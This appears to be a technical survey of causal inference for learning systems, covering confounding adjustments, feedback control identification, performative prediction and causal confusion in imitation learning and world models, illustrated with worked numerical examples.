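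**Adjustment for observed causes** is the calculation that corrected the operator's log when the log recorded whether the slope was wet. The analyst has to assume that the log includes every common cause, and can't confirm this from the log. Each action must also occur at every value of the recorded causes. Recording the coin wouldn't help in the hidden-coin example, because action 1 never occurs when Z is 0 and the calculation needs data on that combination.

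**Front-door adjustment** can sometimes estimate an action's effect without a record of the hidden cause, by using a recorded step between the action and the outcome. Suppose the action in the hidden-coin example can affect the outcome only through a motor, and the motor randomly does the opposite of its command in 10% of runs. If the log records the motor's state, those runs show whether the outcome follows the motor or the coin. The method assumes that the action's whole effect passes through the motor and that the coin doesn't influence the malfunctions.

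**Instruments** are outside influences on the action. Suppose a supervisor tosses a coin each morning and, on heads, reminds the robot operator to push more often. Without a reminder, the operator pushes in 50% of runs and the block moves 4 cm on average. With a reminder, the figures are 70% and 4.4 cm. The extra 0.4 cm comes from 20 percentage points more pushing, so a push adds 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 cm. This is the correct answer, and the analyst did not need to know whether the slope was wet. But the reminder must affect the distance only through pushing. If it also prompted the operator to dry the slope, the calculation would be wrong. If the effect of a push varies between runs, the result is the average effect in the runs where the reminder changed the operator's choice, provided the reminder never stopped the operator from pushing.

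**Proxy variables** are imperfect signs of the hidden cause. Suppose a humidity sensor reads "wet" in 80% of wet runs and 20% of dry runs, whatever the operator does. Among the runs with a push, it reads "wet" 68% of the time. If w is the true share of wet runs, then

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.68

and w is 0.8. By doing the same separately for each distance, an analyst can work out how far the block moves on wet and dry slopes, and then adjust as if the log had recorded the wetness. A sensor that read "wet" half the time regardless would be useless, because every value of w would fit. With several hidden states, the single equation becomes a matrix equation, and the matrix must be invertible. Analysts usually don't know the sensor's error rates, but a second suitable proxy can make up for that.

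*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies this idea to records of decisions over time, such as a doctor's treatment of a patient whose frailty nobody recorded. It uses earlier and current health readings as the two proxies for the hidden context, which here is the frailty. The hidden context has to persist, because if it changed at random every hour, the earlier readings would contain no information about it.

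The proof requires an invertible matrix that relates the previous reading to the patient's full state, which consists of the recorded health and the hidden risk. The simulation has four health readings and two risk levels, so the matrix is eight by four. It has no inverse because it isn't square, so the proof doesn't cover the simulation. The method also corrects only the predicted rewards. Its predictions of the patient's next state still average over the hidden risk levels in the proportions that the doctor's choices produced. In the simulation, the method's policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one from an uncorrected model, which is modest support for the method.

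### Settling for worst-case bounds

When none of these assumptions is credible, the records may still limit how good or bad an action can be. In the hidden-coin example, the demonstrator chose action 1 in half of the runs and the outcome was always 1. Nobody knows what action 1 would have done in the other half, but the outcome must lie between 0 and 1. The average under do(action = 1) is therefore at least

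0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. These are exactly the answers in the two possible worlds, so the bounds are as tight as the data allow. For the untried action, they run from 0 to 1 and tell us nothing.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to long sequences of actions. Let Q(s, a) be the lower bound on the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

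Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [observed average reward + γ × average value of the next state] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst next state]

where γ is the weight on later rewards and a state's value is its highest Q. When the demonstrator took the action, the formula uses what happened. When the demonstrator did something else, it assumes the worst. An agent that maximises Q is guaranteed at least that much reward on average, provided that the range of possible rewards is known and the hidden influence is drawn afresh at every step. That last condition is the opposite of what the proxy method needs, so an analyst has to decide whether the hidden cause lasts.

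Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games in which the learner saw less than the demonstrator. In Pong, they masked the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the records than they are. The cautious learner beat the standard ones in all twelve games. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to Pong, because the opponent's position carries over from one moment to the next.

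### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent performs well and ask what it must know. Their agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Before it decides, the world may shift. For example, something may fix a variable at a certain value, or do so with some probability. The agent is told which shift has occurred. Its regret is the difference between the best possible average utility and the average utility it achieves.

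They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under all such shifts, its choices determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of every variable that influences the utility. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced cases such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

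The main idea of the proof is to find the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly predicting rain or dry weather, and we want to find the probability of rain, r, from the forecasts alone. We tell the forecaster that, with probability q, something will force the weather to be dry. The chance of rain is then (1 − q)r, and a perfect forecaster switches from "rain" to "dry" when this falls to 1/2. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, then r = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If we repeat the procedure with the air pressure fixed at different values and r changes, pressure influences rain.

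The forecast doesn't affect the weather, and the theorem depends on this. The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects its utility by changing the world, so it doesn't cover a robot that pushes a block. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such tasks.

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover agents that act. It applies to an agent that can see the full state of its environment and pursue goals with many steps. The agent is offered a choice between two incompatible goals, for example that an action leads to a certain state at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches between them gives an estimate of the transition's probability. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, this procedure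 estimates a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.075. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model of these probabilities, and it can choose the best action without its choices revealing how likely that action is to succeed.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) obtains a similar result for agents that are good on average across the test goals and may act randomly. Interpreting the recovered model causally requires assuming that the agent's choice of an action has the same effect as setting it from outside. Even then, the model generally can't answer counterfactual questions. When the agent can't see the full state, different hidden mechanisms may produce the same behaviour in every test of limited length. Good performance then shows that the agent's memory distinguishes histories with clearly different futures, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism.

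In all three theorems, an agent has "learned a model" if somebody could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, whether or not the agent has a separate component that it consults. The theorems also assume competence across many shifts or goals, which a high score on one distribution of data doesn't establish. An agent trained on the hidden-coin records can predict every recorded outcome without knowing whether the outcome follows the action or the coin. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however much it would benefit from one. Their theorem therefore implies that an agent trained only on the hidden-coin records can't be reliably robust to all the shifts, since that would require knowledge the records don't contain.

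## Theory of models that change what they predict

A system's own effect can be impossible to recover even from complete records. Control engineers know this problem from machines under automatic feedback, where a controller measures the machine at every step and corrects it according to a fixed rule.

### A controller that hides its own effect

Let y be the tilt of a drone at one moment, u the correction from its motors, and y' the tilt a moment later:

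y' = a·y + b·u + noise

Here a is the share of the tilt that would remain without a correction, and b is the effect of one unit of correction. If the controller always sets u = −0.5y, then

y' = (a − 0.5b)·y + noise

However long the log is, it determines only a − 0.5b. If this value is 0.4, the pair a = 0.9, b = 1 fits, and so does a = 1.4, b = 2. Without the controller, the tilt would shrink by 10% per step under the first model and the drone would slowly level out, while under the second the tilt would grow by 40% per step and the drone would crash. Both models predict equally well as long as the controller follows the same rule.

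*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives the general form. If the controller sets u = K·y, adding any amount Δ to b and subtracting Δ·K from a leaves the data unchanged. An engineer who already knows b can work out a from the same data. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the input always copies one of the measured variables, and shows that knowing the input's effect in advance reduces the information needed from the data.

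Otherwise, the controller has to depart from its rule. If it adds a small random amount e to each correction, so that u = −0.5y + e, then

y' = (a − 0.5b)·y + b·e + noise

Since e is independent of both the tilt and the noise, the average change in y' per unit of e is b. Once b is known, a can be calculated. Running the drone for a while with u = −0.3y would also distinguish the two cases, because the tilt would shrink to 0.6 of its value in the first and 0.8 in the second.

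The random additions make the drone wobble. If the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true b is 1, the cost of estimating b with a standard error of about 0.1 is as follows:

| Standard deviation of e | Steps needed | Increase in the variance of the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 25% |

Both rows have the same total extra disturbance, so a gentler experiment only spreads it over more steps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proves a lower bound on how much performance a learner must give up to reach a given precision.

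How much to spend on learning depends on how long the controller will be in use. Let E be the total extra disturbance. The squared error in the estimates is then roughly proportional to 1/E, and a controller designed from those estimates pays a penalty at every step that is roughly proportional to the squared error. Leaving out constants, the total cost over T steps is

E + T/E

which is lowest at E = √T, where it equals 2√T. The total cost grows with time, but the cost per step falls. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can improve on this √T growth, although other researchers had conjectured that much slower growth was possible. Simple random additions achieve it. Their result covers linear systems with quadratic costs, and they note that undirected randomness works far worse in many other learning problems. Such methods also need a safe starting point. According to *Adapt and Stabilize,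 Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), existing versions require either a controller that already stabilises the machine or very accurate initial estimates.

### Inputs that react to earlier noise

Feedback causes a second problem when disturbances last for more than one step. Suppose a draught cools a room by 2 degrees, and half of that effect persists into the next hour. The thermostat responds with 1 unit of heat, which raises the next hour's temperature by 1 degree. This offsets the remaining 1 degree of cooling, so the room returns to its target. The log shows a burst of heating followed by a normal temperature.

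If draughts and warm spells arrive at random and the thermostat always corrects half of the deviation, the correlation between the heating and the next hour's temperature is exactly zero, so a regression of one on the other would show no effect from the heater. This happens because the heating reacts to earlier noise, and part of that noise is still affecting the room.

In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) explain that fitting a model directly to data recorded while a controller is running can give the wrong answer even with infinite data, unless the model also describes the noise correctly. Switching the controller off would remove the problem, but that may be unsafe for a drone and impossible for a biological system. They instead fit the system and its controller together as one loop, driven by a known outside signal,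 and use their knowledge of the controller to work out the model of the system. They prove that this recovers the true system, given enough data, when the system and controller are both linear.

*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the controller. The method adds a known random signal to the controller's output and uses that signal as an instrument, like the coin toss that decided when the robot operator got a reminder. In the room example, the signal is unrelated to the draughts, so any relation between it and the next hour's temperature must come from the heater. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. However, some controllers that keep a machine stable still make the signal a weak instrument, and the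 method then needs many more observations.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can act on the world much as a controller does. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, and both stay within the same limits, at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces.

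Performative prediction, a framework from 2020, brings the study of models that change what they predict into machine learning. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the basic version, this distribution depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

Suppose a video platform forecasts that each new video will get θ thousand views, and promotes videos more when the forecast is higher. Without promotion, a video would average 10 thousand views. With it, the average is

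10 + 0.5θ

The platform first trains on records from before it promoted anything, and then retrains on the results of each forecast:

| Round | Forecast | Average outcome | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 too low |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 too low |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 too low |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At 20, the forecast has no average error, yet half of the views come from the promotion. Checking the forecast's accuracy can't show this, because the data at that point would look the same if the videos got 20 thousand views whatever the platform did, just as the drone's log fits two different drones. But in the earlier rounds, the outcome rose by 2.5 when the forecast rose by 5, which gives the correct effect of 0.5 if nothing else changed between the rounds.

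The distance from 20 halves in every round because each unit of forecast adds half a unit to the outcome. If it added 1.2 units, the forecasts would run from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general condition for retraining to settle, which is

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the video example, ε is 0.5, and β and γ are both 1 when the loss is half the squared error.

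Retraining can also cycle between forecasts when the response to them changes abruptly at a threshold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes schools that predict which students will graduate and help those at risk. Suppose a group of students has a 40% chance of graduating without tutoring and an 80% chance with it, and the school tutors anyone with a forecast below 60%. No single forecast for this group can come true. A forecast of 40% leads to tutoring and an 80% graduation rate. The retrained model then forecasts 80%, so the school withdraws the tutoring and the rate falls back to 40%.

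*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the term outcome performativity for cases like this, in which the chance of an outcome depends on both a person's features and the prediction about them. The school could escape the cycle by making separate forecasts with and without tutoring, but it would need data on comparable students who did and did not receive it.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would achieve a smaller error on the data that other model produces. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D, then:

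stable: θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

optimal: θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the optimal case, changing θ changes the data as well. Suppose promotion also makes the number of views more predictable, so that its variance is 50 − θ for forecasts near 20. The average squared error of a forecast, after people have responded to it, is

(10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + 50 − θ

At the stable forecast of 20, the error is 0 + 30 = 30. The minimum error is 1 + 28 = 29, at θ = 22, where the average outcome is 21. The optimal forecast is therefore 1 above the average outcome, and ordinary retraining would move it back towards 20.

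Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting the current data better, from steering, which is moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. On the data that a forecast of 20 produces, a forecast of 22 has an error of 4 + 30 = 34, so it fits worse than 20 does. Once the platform deploys the forecast of 22, the data change and its error falls from 34 to 29, so the whole improvement comes from steering. "Optimal" here refers only to the size of the error, and viewers may be no better off.

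The optimal model is also harder to find than a stable one. A platform can test for stability with data from the model it has deployed, but to test for optimality it has to know how people would respond to every other model it could deploy. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that methods for finding the optimum need much stricter conditions, and that most research has dealt with stability.

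The platform can deploy slightly different models to two halves of the population and compare their errors. This resembles the random additions to the drone's controls. In the example, a forecast of 19 gives an error of 31.25 and a forecast of 21 gives 29.25, so the platform should raise its forecast. The comparison is valid only if the forecast for one half doesn't affect the other half.

### When the world is changing too

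The video example assumed that only the forecast changed. Suppose demand rises, so that an unpromoted video would average 11 thousand views instead of 10 thousand. After retraining, the forecast and the average outcome settle at 22 thousand instead of 20 thousand. Half of this rise comes directly from the new demand, and the rest from the model's response to it. An analyst who treats the whole rise as a change in public taste overestimates that change by a factor of two.

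Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to data that shift for both reasons:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

At time t, a share α_t of the data comes from P_t, which the model doesn't influence but which may change on its own. The model influences the remaining data.

Data that the model doesn't influence weakens the feedback. If half of the views data came from a source that always averaged 10, the overall average would be 10 + 0.25θ and retraining would settle at 13.3. The feedback of 1.2, which previously made the forecasts grow without limit, would shrink to 0.6, and the forecasts would settle at 25. But the stable point now moves whenever the outside source's average changes. If that average rose from 10 to 14, the stable point would move from 13.3 to 16. Lee and Zrnic prove that when the feedback is weak enough, the total extra loss from retraining,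 compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable point moves.

They illustrate this with a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people, in which some applicants adjust their features to get a better score. Increasing the uninfluenced share of the data made retraining perform worse when that part changed at random every round, but better when it stayed fixed. The applicants' responses followed a formula that the researchers chose, so the experiment supports the theory's logic but doesn't show how real borrowers react. The results also concern how well a model keeps up with change, which it can do without anybody knowing which changes it caused.

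### Changing the world and learning from it

A platform often tests a model on some people before using it on everybody. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well the test results carry over when people react to the predictions. One of their examples is a navigation app tested in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area.

They prove upper limits on the error of models that learn from such a sample. If at most m of the n people in the sample react in each round, the limits contain a term of the form

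C·(m/n)^(1/p)

where p is a constant of at least 1 that depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. C depends on the number of retraining rounds, among other things, and can grow exponentially with it if people react strongly. Collecting more data makes the other terms smaller but doesn't help with this one if the same share of people react. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. Drivers in San Francisco would follow the app's forecasts and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere would prove them wrong.

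Rodemann and colleagues conclude that changing the world trades off against learning from it. They illustrate this with German employment records for 60,147 people who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's error on the original population would exceed its training error by at most about 0.3 nats, a unit of log loss. The term for people who react accounts for 0.29 of this. The limit is loose, since a forecast of 50% for everyone has a total loss of only 0.69 nats. The records also don't show which changes were reactions to a prediction, and some of these people would presumably have changed anyway.

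The proofs show that the guarantees get weaker as more people react, not that the actual error always grows. The drone's controller has to disturb the tilt to learn, which seems to contradict the trade-off. But the engineer knows the size and timing of each random disturbance, while Rodemann and colleagues assume almost nothing about how people respond.

They therefore advise a company that wants the strongest guarantee for new people to use the model it trained before anyone reacted, and to use the later data to estimate how many people will react.

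### How much a platform could change

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had earlier worked with Meena Jagadeesan on a way to measure a company's ability to steer people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = max over f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is participant u's data under the current system, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the company took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between them. Performative power is therefore the largest average change the company could cause with any action under consideration.

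In the video example, a platform that currently forecasts 20 thousand views and could choose any forecast from 0 to 20 thousand has a power of 10 thousand views per video. If it could only choose between 19 and 21 thousand, its power would be 500 views per video. The measured power depends heavily on which actions and outcomes the investigator includes.

A company's power also limits how much it can gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that ordinary training on existing data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible error, where L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data and P is the company's power. A company with little power therefore has little reason to do more than train on existing data. In their simplified model of a market, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no power in equilibrium.

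Nobody has to try every action to show that a company has power, because the effect of any single action is a lower bound on the maximum. A convenient action is to swap the items in the first and second positions on a page. Let β be the size of the average change in how often people choose the item that was originally first. The argument that P is at least β has three steps:

1. Swapping the two items is one of the company's possible actions, so P is at least as large as the average change it causes.
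2. That change covers everything a person chooses, so it is at least as large as the change for the one item.
3. Changes in opposite directions cancel in β but not in P. If the swap lowers the chance of a click by 0.2 for half of the people and raises it by 0.1 for the other half, β is 0.05, but the average size of the change is 0.15.

The argument assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person chooses. A chart of the most popular videos could violate this assumption, because one viewer's choices affect what the chart shows to others.

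Hardt and colleagues apply the result to a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who estimated that showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second position's average of about 0.023. Performative power in this setting is therefore at least 0.0048. Experiments on live recommendation platforms have since measured other effects of this kind.

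Performative power describes what a company could do from now on. It doesn't measure how much of people's present behaviour the company has already caused, because the comparison starts from the current system rather than from a null action. If the video platform's forecast of 20 had become fixed, its performative power would be zero, although its promotion would still account for half of the views.

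## Experiments that expose confusion in learned models

Trained systems do make the kind of mistakes the theory predicts, and researchers can often provoke these mistakes by changing a single input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, in which two neural networks learn to drive by copying a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake, and it drives worse than the second network despite having more information.

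The usual name for this error is causal confusion. The imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

### Imitators that repeat themselves

De Haan and colleagues trained two groups of imitators on five simulated tasks, including controlling a one-legged hopping robot and playing the video game Pong. Both groups had the same architecture and demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action as an input. In Pong, this action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Both groups learned to predict the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, the group without the extra input approached the expert's score, while the group with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions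 more accurately.

Experts often repeat an action for several steps in a row, so the previous action predicts the next one well. But once an imitator is in control, the previous action is its own, and copying it repeats any mistake. Suppose a driver waits at red lights for an average of 10 seconds, and the recording stores an action every tenth of a second. In 99% of the frames where the car is stopped, the correct action is to stay still. A network that sees the car's speed can score 99% on these frames by always keeping a stopped car still, but it will never leave the first red light. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this the inertia problem.

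A record of the car's recent path also reveals its past actions. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier results from a driving simulation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.83 versus 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, although the collision counts varied a lot.

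Withholding the input that a model copies may not fix the problem. The flight controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld the command, it relied on the measured velocity instead. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, and adding earlier ones often makes a policy worse. Performance can drop even without a record of past actions, because long sequences contain other patterns irrelevant to the task.

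Large models that control robots from images and instructions have the same weakness. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. Every training recording began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the task, the robots lost track of which steps they had completed.

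De Haan and colleagues propose to find the real causes by experiment. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, so a network with n inputs contains 2^n possible policies. They then try out some of these policies and compare the rewards, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. In the dashboard example, switching the light on by hand would show that the light doesn't cause braking, because the human driver wouldn't brake in response.

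### Confusion or covariate shift

Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that rejected the diagnosis of causal confusion and blamed covariate shift, meaning that a learner meets different situations in use than in training. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that feedback causes this shift, because an imitator's small errors change what it sees next and lead it into situations that the expert rarely visited. The proposed remedies include giving more weight to the recordings that resemble the situations the imitator reaches.

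The two explanations overlap, since de Haan and colleagues describe causal confusion as an effect of such a shift. They differ when the right and wrong rules fit the recordings equally well. If the recordings include a few frames in which the driver starts to brake and the light is still off, extra weight on those frames could teach the network to watch for pedestrians. If the light and the brake always coincide, both rules fit perfectly however the frames are weighted. The weighting method also needs some frames in which they don't coincide, because it assumes that every situation the imitator reaches appears often enough in the recordings.

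The previous-action experiments isolate the harm done by one extra input, because everything else stayed the same. The imitators without that input did well, so they had the information they needed, and the experiments therefore don't demonstrate hidden confounding. The most likely cause of the harm is weak support, meaning that the recordings contain few cases in which the previous action and the right action differ.

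### A correction that cancels the original

The problem still affected robotics in November 2026. To improve a trained robot model without changing it, Guo and colleagues added a small network that outputs a correction to the model's action, and trained this network on moments when a human operator took over. The training target is the operator's action minus the model's action. If the model would move the gripper 10 mm and the operator moves it 7 mm, the target is −3 mm.

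It seems natural to show the small network what the model was about to do. But with m for the model's action, h for the operator's and c for the correction, the error is

c − (h − m) = (m + c) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a network trained to produce the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems have the same solutions if the small network receives m and can represent any function of its inputs. The network can subtract the 10 mm it received, and then has to infer the 7 mm from the camera images without help from the much larger model. The solution was to withhold the model's action and supply only the size of the intended movement.

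They compared the versions on a simulated task in which a robot attaches a soft pad to a target area:

| Version | Success rate | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With correction, model's action withheld | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| With correction, model's action supplied | 40.0% | 50.9% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 trials per version. If each version had 40 trials, the gap between 95% and 40% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 57.5% and 40% could be. The overlap also improved in the last row, so the evidence that a confused correction is worse than none is mixed.

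This design differs from the brake light example because the model's action is part of the target. With unlimited recordings of takeovers, the small network could learn to reproduce the operator's actions in those situations. The harm seems to come from learning a hard task from few examples, which is ordinary model error more than confounding.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

World models can make a similar mistake about the actions they receive. In Push-T, a standard simulated task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When the agent is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it. A world model may therefore ignore the action there and learn only the average transition under the expert's behaviour. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens by using models trained on pushing the block to plan routes that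 avoid it.

AnyGoal contains eight such variants of four training tasks: Push-T, moving between two rooms, inserting a peg into a slot and picking up a cube. The physics stays the same, and each variable takes values that also occur in training. Every variable met the researchers' criteria for this: nearly all its values lay within the training range, and at least 95% passed two tests of how typical they were, one based on distance from the average and the other on how densely the training data covered that value.

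A separate test estimated how often the full combinations of action, agent and objects fell in regions that the training data covered well. A low score means familiar values occur in rare combinations. In the peg task, each combination has 33 numbers, so this estimate is probably rough.

The table compares two models with a similar design. One received the true positions and angles from the simulator, while the other, LeWorldModel, worked from images. The error column gives the first model's prediction error on the variant divided by its error on the training task. The other columns give planning success rates on the training task and then on the variant.

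| Variant | Goal | Error, true state | Success, true state | Success, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route (two rooms) | Follow a triangular route | 0.05× | 100% → 100% | 89% → 81% |
| Avoid-T (Push-T) | Reach a corner without touching the block | 1.2× | 93% → 100% | 85% → 27% |
| Avoid-Peg (peg) | Move the arm around the box without touching the peg | 1.5× | 74% → 92% | 27% → 28% |
| Cube-Hop (cube) | Move and turn the gripper without the cube | 14× | 30% → 95% | 31% → 7% |
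| Stack-T (Push-T) | Push the block onto the target with the opposite rotation | 476× | 93% → 71% | 85% → 46% |
| Anti-goal (Push-T) | Push the block from the target to a corner | 52× | 93% → 81% | 85% → 57% |
| Extract-Peg (peg) | Pull the peg out and put it elsewhere | 54× | 74% → 17% | 27% → 6% |
| Cube-Diagonal (cube) | Grip the cube by opposite edges | 940× | 30% → 19% | 31% → 27% |

The first four variants need no deliberate contact with an object. All three models that received the true state planned at least as well on these as on their training tasks, but worse on the four variants with contact. Poor vision therefore can't explain the whole problem.

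The largest error ratios look more dramatic than they are because they start from tiny errors. On Cube-Diagonal, the first model's error rose 940-fold, to about 0.053. Another true-state model's error fell 42% on the same variant, from 0.052 to 0.030. The second model wasn't much better at the new task, and its ratio looks so much better mainly because it was already bad at the old task.

Nam and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to how actions and objects interact. In open space, a command to move left has the same effect wherever the block is, so a model can reuse what it learned elsewhere. When the robot touches an object, the effect depends on the position and angle of both. They prove that a model can still predict new combinations if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the training data cover the combinations of those variables that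 the new task needs, and the model has learned the correct rule for each kind of interaction.

The avoidance task that motivated the study was easy for models given the true state. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 85% to 27%, although its prediction error rose by only 42%. A related image model stayed at 85%. It was also trained to infer the action from two consecutive states, which encourages it to represent the changes that actions cause. The failure to avoid the block therefore seems to come mainly from how some models represent images. However, the related model's success fell from 85% to 32% on Stack-T.

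Models can plan worse even when the images are familiar. On the triangular route, only the agent's position changes, so the images look like those in training. All five image models predicted 25 steps ahead more accurately on this route than on the training task, but three planned worse.

A more direct test looks at whether the model uses the action at all. Nam and colleagues held the situation s fixed, replaced the recorded action a with each of nine others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed:

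sensitivity(s) = average over a′ of ‖prediction(s, a) − prediction(s, a′)‖

In all four environments, sensitivity was lower where the expert's goal left little choice of action, such as far from the block in Push-T. This fits the theory that the model partly predicts the expert's habits. The researchers point out that low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. Comparing the predictions with the true changes in the simulator would provide stronger evidence.

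The tests with the true state come close to isolating missing support, because the models received the variables that matter for the next step. But they don't completely separate missing support from model error, because some variants may be harder. The models might fail on pulling out a peg even if they had trained on it, and the tests can't rule this out because Nam and colleagues trained only on the original tasks.

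### Actions inferred from video

Recordings with labelled robot actions are expensive, while videos of people using their hands are plentiful. A latent action model makes such videos usable by inferring a substitute for the missing labels:

1. An encoder compares two consecutive frames and summarises the change in a short list of numbers, the latent action.
2. A decoder receives the first frame and the latent action, and tries to reproduce the second frame.
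3. Training reduces the decoder's error. A world model then learns to predict video from the latent actions, and a final stage connects them to real robot commands.

The weakness is that the latent action comes from the outcome. If the camera moves or a ball rolls past, the decoder does better when the latent action includes that change. The world model then treats some of the world's own changes as part of the action.

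Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, measured this in DreamDojo, a large robot world model. They showed its encoder the same frame twice, and then a frame and a copy shifted by three pixels. Nobody acts in either case, so the latent action should be close to zero. The first three rows below give its median size relative to that of an ordinary latent action:

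| Test | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Same frame twice | 0.527 | 0.043 |
| Frame shifted sideways | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Frame shifted vertically | 0.529 | 0.064 |
| Excess similarity from a shared scene | 0.151 | 0.014 |

In the last row, latent actions for different activities in the same recording had an average similarity of 0.283 before debiasing, while those for the same activity in different recordings averaged only 0.132. The encoder was therefore grouping clips more by scene than by action. Debiasing removed most of this gap by lowering the similarity within recordings. The similarity for the same activity across recordings barely changed, at 0.131.

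The debiasing changed the training in three ways. Errors on hands, robots and handled objects counted for more than errors in the background. Clips of the same broad activity, such as pouring, had to have similar latent actions. A calibration term kept the latent action small when nothing changed between the frames. This term penalises any response above 0.05 to a repeated frame, so the fall to 0.043 mainly shows that the training reached its target. The results for shifted frames are more informative, because the method didn't train on them directly.

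The improvement carried over to the world model. Wei and colleagues tracked points on the robot and the objects it handled, and compared their movements with the correct ones. When the robot's command was zero, the larger version of the model had an average error of 9.4 pixels before debiasing and 2.2 pixels after it. When the command came from a different video, the error fell only from 24.8 to 21.1 pixels, so the model still followed unfamiliar actions poorly. The zero-command test also counts any movement as an error, even that of a correctly predicted falling object.

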